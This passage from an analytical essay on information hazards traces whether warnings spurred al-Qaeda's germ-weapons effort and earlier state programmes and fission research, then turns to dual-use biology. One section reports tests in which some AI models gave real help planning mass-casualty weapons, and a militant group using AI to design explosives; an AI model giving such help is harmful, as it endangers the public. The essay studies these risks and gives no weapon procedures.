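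People have used his sentence to support three claims: that warnings made al-Qaeda want weapons of mass destruction, that they led it to choose germs, and that they caused it to start when it did. The dates help to tell these claims apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Al-Qaeda's formal structure includes a committee on weapons of mass destruction |
| 1990s | Al-Qaeda pays $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan |
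| March 1995 | The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo releases nerve gas in the Tokyo subway |
| November 1997 | Cohen holds up the bag of sugar |
| 1997–98 | Al-Qaeda's biological effort begins, according to Leitenberg |
| 1998 | Bin Laden calls acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty |
| April 1999 | Zawahiri writes to Atef |
| May 1999 | The programme begins, according to Pita and Gunaratna |

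Al-Qaeda almost certainly did not get its interest in mass killing from warnings, because it had a committee for the purpose years before Cohen went on television. The uranium purchase Harmouch describes cost at least 375 times as much as the whole budget for "Yogurt". Harmouch says that a test in Cyprus found the uranium genuine, but the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen thinks the group very likely bought radioactive waste. Harmouch also quotes American officials who believed that bin Laden almost certainly had access to a nerve agent, though that was their suspicion and not something al-Qaeda wrote down. A separate article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes another memo from before the September 11 attacks, in which the group's weapons researcher asked his superiors for more information about nuclear weapons.

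The case is stronger for the claim that warnings influenced the choice of germs. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he wasn't trying to embarrass the Americans. His account also resembles Bostrom's search argument, in which an adversary that already wants a terrible weapon lets the defender narrow down the options.

But he was also trying to persuade Atef to spend money and find people, and saying that the enemy had known about something for eighty years while they had only just noticed was a good way to make him hurry. He credits the book with much of the rest of his case, including the difficulty of defence. The warnings may have prompted him to read about the subject, but what he read did a lot to persuade him.

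It isn't clear which weapons Zawahiri meant. A passage from an earlier book by Bergen, as transcribed on the website 911plus, explains "these weapons" as chemical and biological. Leitenberg's version inserts only "biological weapons". If Zawahiri meant both, he was claiming that al-Qaeda had overlooked chemical weapons until its enemies mentioned them. That is hard to believe, because newspapers around the world had covered a nerve gas attack in Tokyo four years earlier.

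If the effort began in early 1997, Cohen's broadcast came too late to cause it. If it began in May 1999, eighteen months had passed since the broadcast, which is a long time to wait before acting on it. A gradual build-up of warnings would fit either date. Zawahiri's message to Atef can't mark the start of al-Qaeda's interest, because in it he reminds Atef that they have already discussed looking for a specialist.

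In his memoirs, George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead attributed al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's attack. Tenet isn't an ideal witness. Leitenberg points out that Tenet told the Senate in 2002 that bin Laden was "pursuing" a sophisticated research programme and in 2003 that he had a sophisticated capability, although the invasion appears to have ended the programme before Tenet said either. Still, the two explanations are compatible, because Aum's attack was one of the events that made American officials worry about germ weapons, so the warnings Zawahiri heard may have been partly about Aum. In that case, he might have learned the same lesson from the news even if every official had kept quiet.

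Aum also shows that a group can come up with the idea of using germ weapons on its own. It began trying to produce them in 1990. An earlier cult, the Rajneeshees, used salmonella to make people ill in Oregon in 1984, hoping to influence a local election. Leitenberg dates the start of exaggerated talk about bioterrorism in Washington to 1986 and its most successful "sales campaign" to the years from 1995 to 2001. The Rajneeshees therefore acted before the talk began, and Aum started before the most successful campaign. This is a small sample, but these two cults make up most of the available cases.

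In terms of the break-even condition, Zawahiri's sentence is reasonable evidence that a warning can increase an adversary's interest, but it doesn't show by how much. A given increase also matters less for an adversary like al-Qaeda, which was already spending heavily on other weapons of mass destruction.

### Exaggeration and "the wrong audiences"

Leitenberg objects to false warnings about bioterrorism. In the late 1990s, he writes, the standard claim was that a biological attack was bound to happen eventually. Officials and experts used the word "bioterrorism" for everything from a state's arsenal to a cult's inept efforts, which made it easy to assume that terrorists could do what only states could. Exercises for policymakers also overstated the threat. One of the most influential, a 2001 smallpox scenario called Dark Winter, assumed that each infected person would infect ten others,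 when the historical average was three.

Leitenberg argued in 2005 that overheated American discussion had interested "the wrong audiences" in biological weapons. A favourable summary by the Carnegie Endowment called the monograph a much-needed antidote to exaggeration. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) makes a stronger claim, that this discussion "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's programme and that scaremongers would bear much of the blame if terrorists succeeded with a biological weapon. It quotes Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a veteran terrorism researcher, in support: "We invented nuclear terror." Leitenberg's related book chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, keeps "provoked" but drops "specifically". All these versions rest on the same sentence from the same memo, which is too little evidence for the 2009 wording.

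The more modest version is believable, and it matters that the warnings were exaggerated. Zawahiri remembered them for the claim that the weapons were easy to make, which he discovered was false. Aum had scientists and, according to Bergen, access to hundreds of millions of dollars, but it never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. If an official had explained on television in 1997 how badly Aum had failed, that would have been true and would have given al-Qaeda a reason not to pursue these weapons. Some specialists in and around the government were saying such things at the time, Leitenberg notes, but few people listened after the attacks of 2001.

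Even if the book had been accurate, though, it would still have contained things that attracted Zawahiri. Some of what he took from it, such as the difficulty of defending against a large attack, was not obviously wrong.

Exaggeration might even have done some good by luring al-Qaeda into a project beyond its abilities, but it would be unwise to rely on this. The project cost so little that it can hardly have delayed the group's other plans, and al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks while the project was under way.

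Events after 2001 fit poorly with Leitenberg's argument that alarm provokes programmes. Warnings became far louder, and by his own count the US government authorised $57 billion for biodefence between the anthrax letters of 2001 and early 2009. Yet he reports no sign in those years that al-Qaeda had resumed its work or that any other international terrorist group had started a programme. Groups hiding from drones may have had no time for biological weapons work, or the effect of warnings may always have been small.

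Al-Qaeda's leaders kept writing about such weapons, and Harmouch has collected what they published between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 the group released a book by Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy leader, that urged jihadists to place talented young people in elite universities and to pay for weapons research. In 2023 Saif al-Adel, its de facto leader, argued that only weapons of mass destruction would deter the group's enemies. Their reasons include revenge for weapons that America and Israel have used and the value of frightening people. Al-Qaeda also observed that COVID-19, an invisible enemy, had ruined the economies of major nations. It does not credit an American warning for its interest in these weapons in any passage Harmouch quotes. These passages are propaganda, so they are less reliable evidence of motive than a private message, but they suggest that an enemy's arsenal or a pandemic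 can draw attention to a weapon as effectively as a speech can.

### What the warnings achieved

The programme was nonetheless real. Al-Qaeda had shown it could kill thousands of people, and its second-in-command ran the programme personally. He recruited a scientist with a doctorate and had a laboratory under construction. If officials had kept quiet about germ weapons for fear of interesting him, they would have been ignoring a real threat.

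Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack on the United States because America and its allies worked relentlessly to prevent it, and that their vigilance has since waned. The article quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who credits the American government, and the CIA and the National Security Agency in particular. Both have an interest in this conclusion, since Morell was praising his own agency and Harmouch runs a security consultancy that contracts with the government. That doesn't make them wrong, and the police and intelligence services of several countries did arrest Ahmed, Sufaat and the people around them.

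But the hijackings of September 2001, not warnings about anthrax, led to the invasion of Afghanistan. Four years of public alarm had not led the United States to Zawahiri's laboratory. The presidential commission found that American intelligence had only limited insight into the programme before the war, and that the programme was further along than analysts had thought.

Some of the preparation it did inspire was for the wrong attack. Leitenberg reports that security advisers told the director of the World Trade Center that the threat was chemical and biological, so the director bought protective suits and training for the security staff. Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense was selling surplus laboratory equipment that could help someone produce germ weapons, for about ten cents on the dollar. Congressional investigators found in 2003 that middlemen had resold some of it to buyers in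 countries including Malaysia, Egypt and the Philippines. The sales they examined began in October 1999, when Cohen was still Secretary of Defense.

A warning is useful if it improves defence. In this case the defence was slow to arrive and poorly targeted, but it was not worthless, because stocks of medicine and alert doctors help against any attacker, including one nobody had in mind. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 made 22 people ill and killed five of them, and the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

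### Hoaxes, hijackings and news coverage

One memo can't show how often publicity leads to imitation. For that, researchers need events that happen often enough to count.

The closest thing to a count for anthrax comes from the hoaxes that followed the publicity of the late 1990s. FBI officials told Congress in 1999 that the bureau had opened 74 investigations involving weapons of mass destruction in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and that more than half of the 1998 cases concerned biological agents. Most were hoaxes, and anthrax was the agent most often named. In October 1998, clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee received letters that supposedly contained it.

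The rise began soon after Cohen's broadcast, but there was other publicity too. In February 1998 the FBI's arrest of a man in Las Vegas on suspicion of possessing anthrax made national news, though the material turned out to be harmless animal vaccine. Each hoax then made headlines as well. With only a few yearly totals and no comparison group, nobody can say how much of the increase was due to officials, reporters or earlier hoaxers. People may also have become quicker to report suspicious envelopes.

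Leitenberg faults analysts of the period for counting hoaxes as "biological" events, which made the threat appear to be growing. An official could therefore warn the public, inspire people to mail harmless powder, and cite those hoaxes as proof that the warning was justified.

Aircraft hijackings provide better data because they were once common. Robert Holden, in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), fitted a mathematical model to hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972, in which each attempt could raise the rate of later ones. He found that successful hijackings led to further attempts of the same type while unsuccessful ones had no noticeable effect, so would-be hijackers were apparently copying what worked. No terrorist group has yet succeeded with germ weapons on a scale that would invite copying, so on this evidence warnings of a hypothetical attack should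 inspire fewer imitators than news of a real one.

In *The Effect of Media Attention on Terrorism* (2017), the economist Michael Jetter tested whether news coverage of terrorism of all kinds leads to more attacks. A correlation between the two is weak evidence of this, because reporters go where the violence is. Jetter needed something that changed the coverage without changing the terrorists' plans, so he used natural disasters in the United States. A hurricane in Florida can displace coverage of a bombing in Pakistan from the *New York Times*, but it shouldn't otherwise affect the bombers. Using 61,132 attack days in 201 countries, he estimated that one additional *Times* article about terrorism in a country increased the number of attacks that followed there by about 1.4.

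In a companion paper, *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), he applied the same method to American television coverage of al-Qaeda after September 2001, with deaths in disasters worldwide as the distraction. He estimated that one minute of coverage in a 30-minute news programme led to roughly one more al-Qaeda attack in the following week.

These estimated effects are large, but they depend on the assumption that disasters influence terrorists only through the news. They also apply only to marginal coverage, meaning stories that editors would drop on a busy day, so they are not evidence that ignoring the September 11 attacks would have prevented hundreds of others.

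Even taken at face value, the studies are about groups that already had explosives and people willing to use them. Publicity rewarded these groups for attacking, and they could respond within a week by doing more of what they already knew how to do. While a hoaxer needs only an envelope, a weapons programme takes specialists, materials and years. If publicity influences such a programme at all, it would do so by affecting a decision that somebody makes once, in private. There have been so few of these programmes that no statistical method could separate the effect of warnings from everything else. Jetter's results make it more plausible that terrorists pay attention to what their enemies say about them, but don't show whether Zawahiri would have sent his message without Cohen.

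### Warnings about AI and biological weapons

The same question has now come up about AI. In September 2026, Peter Bergen reviewed twenty-five years of what he calls hype about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in CTC Sentinel, West Point's counterterrorism journal. The Islamic State once controlled a population larger than New York City's but produced only crude chemical weapons. Aum's nerve gas killed 13 people in a crowded subway, while a lone gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

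But Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may change this. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned publicly that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. The following month, the journal published tests in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack.

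Bergen finds the new warnings more credible than the old ones because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, because people who sell a technology benefit when the public believes it is powerful. A rival could therefore dismiss Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview as marketing. Test results are a better reason to believe the warnings. Cohen's bag of sugar represented a weapon that al-Qaeda could not make, whereas anybody can ask an AI model a question and see its answer.

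That difference also makes the new warnings potentially more useful to terrorists. Zawahiri learned from his enemies that he should look for a specialist, then searched for two years without finding a good one. A terrorist who hears that AI models outperform virologists has learned where he might find a substitute for the specialist.

So far there is no public record of a terrorist group taking up AI because someone warned about it, and Bergen reports no such case. The nearest evidence, which Bergen summarises, is a July 2026 study of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University. Juelich interviewed 27 former members and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Islamic State members had come to train the group in person, so it learned at least part of what it knew about AI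 from allies rather than from its enemies' speeches.

Terrorists probably don't hear about AI mainly through warnings, since more than a billion people use it and its makers advertise it widely. In 1997, by contrast, most people rarely thought about germ weapons. A warning could still add the narrower idea that AI might help with biology.

The absence of evidence shouldn't reassure anyone much, though. Zawahiri's message was two and a half years old when Cullison bought the computers. If the thief had wiped the disks before selling them, or if Cullison's own laptop had survived the trip, nobody outside al-Qaeda would have known about the message. Someone may have written a similar message about AI this year, and it could be just as long before anyone else reads it.

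## What the history of state weapons programmes shows

A government might start a weapons programme because the public is alarmed, its spies report on a rival, its own scientists want one, or somebody has shown that the weapon works. States employ far more people on such programmes than al-Qaeda did and keep far more records, but the records that would explain their decisions are often unavailable. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Russia still keeps secret every document from the time when the Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme. The early history of the atomic bomb is much better documented, because the physicists involved argued about secrecy in letters and telegrams that survive.

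### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol banning the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. According to a popular story, the ban persuaded a Japanese army doctor named Shiro Ishii that germ weapons were worth pursuing. TheCollector's *Unit 731* says he deduced that germ warfare must be effective because people feared and opposed it so much. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* tells nearly the same story. If the story is true, it is a very pure example of an attention hazard, since the people who drew Ishii's attention to the weapon were trying to get rid of it.

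The protocol also left him room to act. As Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains, it belongs to the laws of war and did not in itself stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. A state could learn from it that other states feared germ weapons, then build some without breaking it. (Zanders also credits the protocol with laying the foundations for the later treaties that banned the weapons altogether.)

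Ishii's actions are better documented than his thinking. In 1928 he began a long tour of Europe and gathered research on germ warfare from several countries. He told his superiors that bacteria would cost less to produce than conventional weapons. In 1932, on his initiative, the army set up a research laboratory at its medical school in Tokyo. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* describes how this laboratory became the base for a network of secret units, which experimented on people and eventually tested their weapons on Chinese cities.

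The evidence that Ishii made this inference is weak. Both accounts are popular retellings, and an officer seeking money would have had reason to mention the world's fear of germ weapons whether or not that fear had first drawn his interest. (Zawahiri's message to Atef raises the same difficulty.) Seven years also passed between the protocol and the laboratory.

Other army doctors knew about the ban and were not impressed. After the First World War, Major Leon Fox of the US Army wrote a report concluding that modern sanitation had made germ warfare nothing to worry about. *Medical Aspects of Chemical and Biological Warfare* notes that Japan was already developing its programme as he wrote. If the ban had been enough to interest an army, dozens of countries would have had programmes by the mid-1930s, but only a few did. More likely, the ban gave an ambitious officer a good argument in an army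 that wanted to expand across Asia and liked the idea of cheap weapons. Without the ban, he would probably have used his other arguments.

### Fear of a German programme

Britain and France worried about Germany, and in 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published what he said were secret German documents describing tests with harmless bacteria in the Paris Métro and the London Underground. Nobody has shown that the documents were genuine. Nordmann (2008) devotes a chapter of *The Tyranny of Experts*, "Wickham Steed Fans the Embers", to the episode. Nordmann argues that the early germ weapons programmes grew out of fear, ignorance and misread intelligence about rivals, with no real military need behind them.

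Zilinskas's dates fit part of this. France had a small programme in the 1930s and ended it in 1940 as the German army approached. Britain started one in 1937, and Canada was considering one by the end of the decade. According to Zilinskas, Germany had no offensive programme. Nordmann counts Germany among the six states with programmes, and there is some evidence of offensive research at an SS institute that studied insects. But that research took place during the war, so it cannot have justified a British decision in 1937. The fear still had some basis, because German agents had infected Allied horses and mules in the First World War.

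While Britain and France were watching Germany, the two largest programmes were growing in Japan and the Soviet Union. Western intelligence agencies knew very little about the Soviet programme, although Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, a Soviet minister, came close to announcing it in February 1938. In a speech that Western newspapers reported, he said his country would not use gas or germs first but was "prepared—fully prepared" to use them against an enemy who did. The Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion. Zilinskas doesn't trace any foreign programme to the speech.

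After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, two of its intelligence officers gathered much more information about Soviet chemical and biological work from prisoners of war. Some of it was wrong, but much was useful, including a list of institutes around Moscow and Leningrad. If Zilinskas is right about Germany, it did not build germ weapons despite having fairly good reports about a rival, whereas Britain built them partly because of false reports about one.

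The United States reconsidered germ warfare in 1941 and 1942, after Fox had dismissed it, and began its programme in 1943. By then it was at war with Japan, which did have germ weapons, so Nordmann's claim that there was no actual threat is too strong for the American case. American officials would almost certainly have acted without any rumour about the Paris Métro. Britain probably would have too once the war began, in which case the reports about Germany brought its programme forward by two or three years. Nordmann also acknowledges that much of the record is still classified or missing from the archives, so nobody can say exactly how much the British relied on Steed.

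By raising fears of weapons that Germany did not have, the false reports contributed to the development of Allied weapons, and they may also have indirectly encouraged Soviet weapons work. Soon after the war, the Soviet government learned about the joint work of Britain, Canada and the United States, and Zilinskas lists this among three reasons why it strengthened its own programme.

### How Soviet geneticists sold a weapon

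The Soviet programme itself did not begin with anyone's warning. Typhus had infected between 20 and 30 million people in Soviet territory from 1918 to 1922, and Russian troops had suffered terribly from German gas. In 1928 Yakov Fishman, who ran the army's chemical weapons agency, reported that a small laboratory he had set up had shown germ weapons to be feasible. The military leadership ordered a programme that year. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, observes that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy then, and that no other country had such a programme. (His slides for a University of Maryland (2013) presentation allow for France as a possible exception.)

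American publications later helped the Soviet programme. Theodor Rosebury, who had headed a laboratory for airborne infections at the US Army's wartime germ weapons centre, published a long article in 1947 and a book in 1949. Some of the Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said these publications were the main reason their government strengthened the programme in the 1950s. Leitenberg adds that Rosebury stressed spreading germs through the air, which became the chief Soviet method. Of the state cases, this is the closest to that of Zawahiri and his book. But by then the Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons for twenty years, and its army had just captured and interrogated Japanese scientists from Unit 731. Rosebury is therefore more likely to have influenced the programme's size and direction than its existence.

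The US Department of Defense also published or declassified reports in the 1960s and 1970s that included designs for small germ bombs, and a Soviet bomblet closely resembles one of them. This was a straightforward data hazard, and the harm is unusually easy to see because investigators can compare the two designs.

By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yet around 1971 the leadership approved an enormous expansion based on new genetic engineering techniques, which eventually included 40 to 50 facilities.

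Most of the former weapons scientists credit this to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant chemist, loyal Communist Party member and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He had many contacts in the West and could see Soviet biology falling further behind. A colleague, Aleksandr Baev, recalled that two things unrelated to weapons had caught his own attention: an article in *Nature* in November 1969 about isolating a set of bacterial genes, and the news that the US Congress had granted $10 million for genetics.

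In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed modern biology to make better germ weapons. Zilinskas calls this "playing the military card". Several of the scientists said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for his science. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure the remark is authentic.

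Ovchinnikov needed a military ally and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who had long directed the germ weapons programme and did not want to lose it. Zilinskas argues that Soviet officers read American publications as though an American censor had approved them. In 1970 a US Army journal published "Ethnic Weapons", an article about agents that would harm only some races. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government supported the idea. In a 1977 article, two retired Soviet generals cited American budget documents from 1963 and 1970 as proof that the United States was working on "genetic weapons". Zilinskas is certain that Smirnov saw both articles, but the generals' article illustrates only how Soviet officers thought, since it appeared too late to explain a decision made in 1971.

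The account is plausible and draws on many interviews, but it is partly hearsay. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum, had heard about it from friends and had never read it.

### The renunciation and the double agents

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons. It destroyed its stocks in front of reporters and began turning its laboratories over to cancer research. The Soviet health minister toured the former weapons buildings in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Soviet Union had to make germ weapons because the Americans were still making them, but it never showed them any evidence.

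American agencies had been encouraging this belief. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American germ research, at first to mislead it about which germs were being studied. They did this partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, the agencies added the lie that the United States had kept a hidden germ weapons programme. Hardly anyone else in the American government knew about the deception. In 1971 somebody at a State Department briefing told the National Security Council, and the deception stopped by the middle of the year.

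Writers often confuse this with Operation Shocker, a related FBI and Army deception that used an army sergeant named Cassidy as a double agent. Shocker mainly concerned chemical weapons, though it included some papers on botulinum toxin. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's report that Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, told a conference that Shocker may have spurred the Soviet Union to make deadlier chemical and biological agents. Ramsay also cites a newspaper headline saying that an American blunder had "triggered" a global race for germ bombs.

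Historians who have studied the deception agree that it was foolish but disagree about whether it mattered. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, raised the possibility that American intelligence had been too clever. The fullest treatment is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes its claim that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, more cautiously calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Zilinskas's 2016 list of six factors behind the Soviet decision does not include the deception.

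The timing fits, since Leitenberg dates the approval of the expansion to the end of 1971, a few months after the deception ended. Little else supports the connection. According to Leitenberg's slides, none of the available Politburo papers mentions the deception, none of the descriptions of the 1971 memorandum or the decision refers to it, and no former Soviet scientist had heard of it. Its absence from the papers and the scientists' ignorance of it mean little, because the papers he obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and almost none of the scientists had the clearance to know why the leadership decided anything.

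Soviet leaders had a reason to expand their programme whether or not they believed the deception, which is another reason to doubt that it was decisive. If they thought the Americans were still making germ weapons, they had a reason to match them. If they believed Nixon, they could gain an advantage that no rival shared. Leitenberg lists this second motive too, and Zilinskas thinks the military hoped to surprise the United States with weapons it had no defence against. If either belief would have led Soviet leaders to expand, changing their minds about the Americans would not have stopped them. The deception may have made it easier to win over doubtful generals, but without Ovchinnikov, a programme that the military had thought of closing might well have stayed small.

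### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

The physicist Leo Szilard spent years trying to stop a dangerous idea from spreading. In 1933, while a refugee in England, he began to wonder about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in a few friendly countries. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists thought his scheme was unworkable and suspected him of wanting to make money.

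In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough new neutrons to keep it going. Szilard, now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a French team working on the same question. In March both groups detected these neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, but the French had already reported their result in *Nature*.

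The number of neutrons each split nucleus released was important and still unpublished. Szilard's friends sent Joliot's team a telegram asking him to hold back further results. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and American laboratories were joining it. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, expected copies of withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and feared losing the credit and the money for research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. A muddled American press release had also convinced his team that the main result was already public.

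On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The New York group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible; the true figure is about 2.5. Scientists reacted to the paper immediately. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

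Of all these cases, this one offers the best evidence that publication led governments to act, though they learned what the work meant from their own physicists, who had read it in *Nature*. Szilard could not have kept the general idea quiet for long. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, finds it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a terrible bomb had come closer. A successful pact might have delayed the letters by some months, which could have mattered with a war about to start.

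Szilard wanted his own side to know that a bomb might be possible. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, attributes the early efforts to restrict publication and to get government support to the same small group around him. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might already be working on a bomb. The warning was authoritative, but it achieved little at first. The Nuclear Museum describes the resulting committee as poorly funded and held back by scientists' doubts that a bomb was possible. When Szilard asked the committee in April 1940 to do something about secrecy, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

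After an earlier attempt at secrecy failed, physicists withheld a reactor measurement in 1940, and this time secrecy worked. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons down, and carbon works only if it absorbs almost none of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it low enough for carbon to work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, Fermi lost his temper, and a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to withhold the result. Later in 1940 German physicists measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon in favour of heavy water, which they never had enough of.

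The secrecy probably slowed the Germans somewhat, but it's doubtful that it denied them a bomb. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though later research makes this less likely. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the carbon had spoiled the measurement. The army still stayed with heavy water because it judged that pure enough carbon would cost too much. Germany also lacked the resources for a project on the American scale.

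Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would split easily. That element was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of the process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and within weeks Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The idea of a bomb had been in the newspapers for over a year by then, but the physicists could still protect the details of how to make one.

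### What Flyorov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the same silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, and Flyorov expected a response. In early 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, looked for one in the foreign journals at a library in Voronezh and found none. He also saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one.

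Flyorov's letter survives, so there is little doubt about his reasoning, and he was right. The case is a good example of what Bostrom means by suppression that backfires, but it is less clear that the letter changed anything. Soviet spies in Britain had been sending detailed reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's government would almost certainly have learned of the American project without Flyorov. In September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, but it made the bomb an all-out priority only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima.

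Even Flyorov learned less from the journals than he would have from the missing papers. He could work out that the Americans had something to hide, but not that carbon would work in a reactor or plutonium in a bomb.

Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov modelled his memorandum on one that a physicist had sent to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Zilinskas dates the physicist's memorandum to 1938, which is very unlikely to be right because fission was unknown until that December. Flyorov's letter would fit better and may have been the model.

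### Insiders and timing

The table grades the evidence and gives a judgement on whether each state would have acted anyway.

| Decision | Most likely cause | Would the state have acted anyway? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's germ weapons laboratory, 1932 | Ishii's lobbying, perhaps helped by the Geneva ban | Probably, without the ban | Weak: popular accounts of his motive |
| Britain's germ weapons programme, 1937 | Fear of Germany, fed partly by false reports | Probably, by about 1940 | Thin: good dates, few records of motive |
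| The US germ weapons programme, 1943 | War with Germany and Japan | Almost certainly | Fair |
| The Soviet expansion, about 1971 | Lobbying by Ovchinnikov and Smirnov | Probably without the deception, perhaps not without the lobbying | Moderate: many interviews, no documents |
| British and German fission research, 1939 | The French paper, through each country's own physicists | Yes, some months later | Strong: letters from the time |
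| The Soviet bomb, 1942–45 | Spies' reports, then Hiroshima | Almost certainly, without Flyorov | Strong on his inference, weaker on its effect |

In nearly every case, someone officials already had reason to listen to, such as an army doctor, a general or a physicist, turned a piece of information into a proposal. Public alarm alone rarely led a government to act. The information behind a proposal could come from a treaty, a genetics paper, a false document or a gap in a journal. It did not have to be true, and its author usually hadn't meant it as a warning. Ishii, Fishman and Ovchinnikov all had something to gain from a programme, and each had more than one argument for it, so removing one argument might not have stopped them.

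Disclosure had clearer effects on timing and design. The French paper prompted physicists to write to their governments within days, and Soviet engineers copied an American bomblet. A demonstration could have a greater effect than a published paper or a copied design. Stalin had known about the American bomb for years, but he fully backed a Soviet one only after Hiroshima.

This evidence is biased because historians mostly study programmes that somebody started. Fox's report and Germany's restraint are rare evidence of states that heard about a weapon and left it alone, at least for a time. If a minister somewhere never considered germ weapons because nobody had mentioned them, there would be no archival record of that success.

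## How biosecurity handles dangerous information

Biologists have to guess how governments or terrorists might use a piece of information before it is released, often with a finished paper and a journal waiting for it. The hard cases come from dual-use research, which is done for good ends but whose results could also help someone do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) examines three such cases and argues that security rules still concentrated on dangerous materials when dangerous information was becoming the greater worry.

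They also repeat, as settled history, the claims that the Geneva Protocol inspired Japan's germ weapons and that American alarm prompted al-Qaeda's programme. The evidence for both claims is weaker than this suggests, but the lessons they draw from their three cases don't depend on either.

### Mousepox, bird flu and a toxin

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published their finding that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so a similar change might make the smallpox vaccine ineffective.

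Two committees had approved the experiment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had raised the possibility of a lethal virus but thought it unlikely. Another group at the same institution later argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

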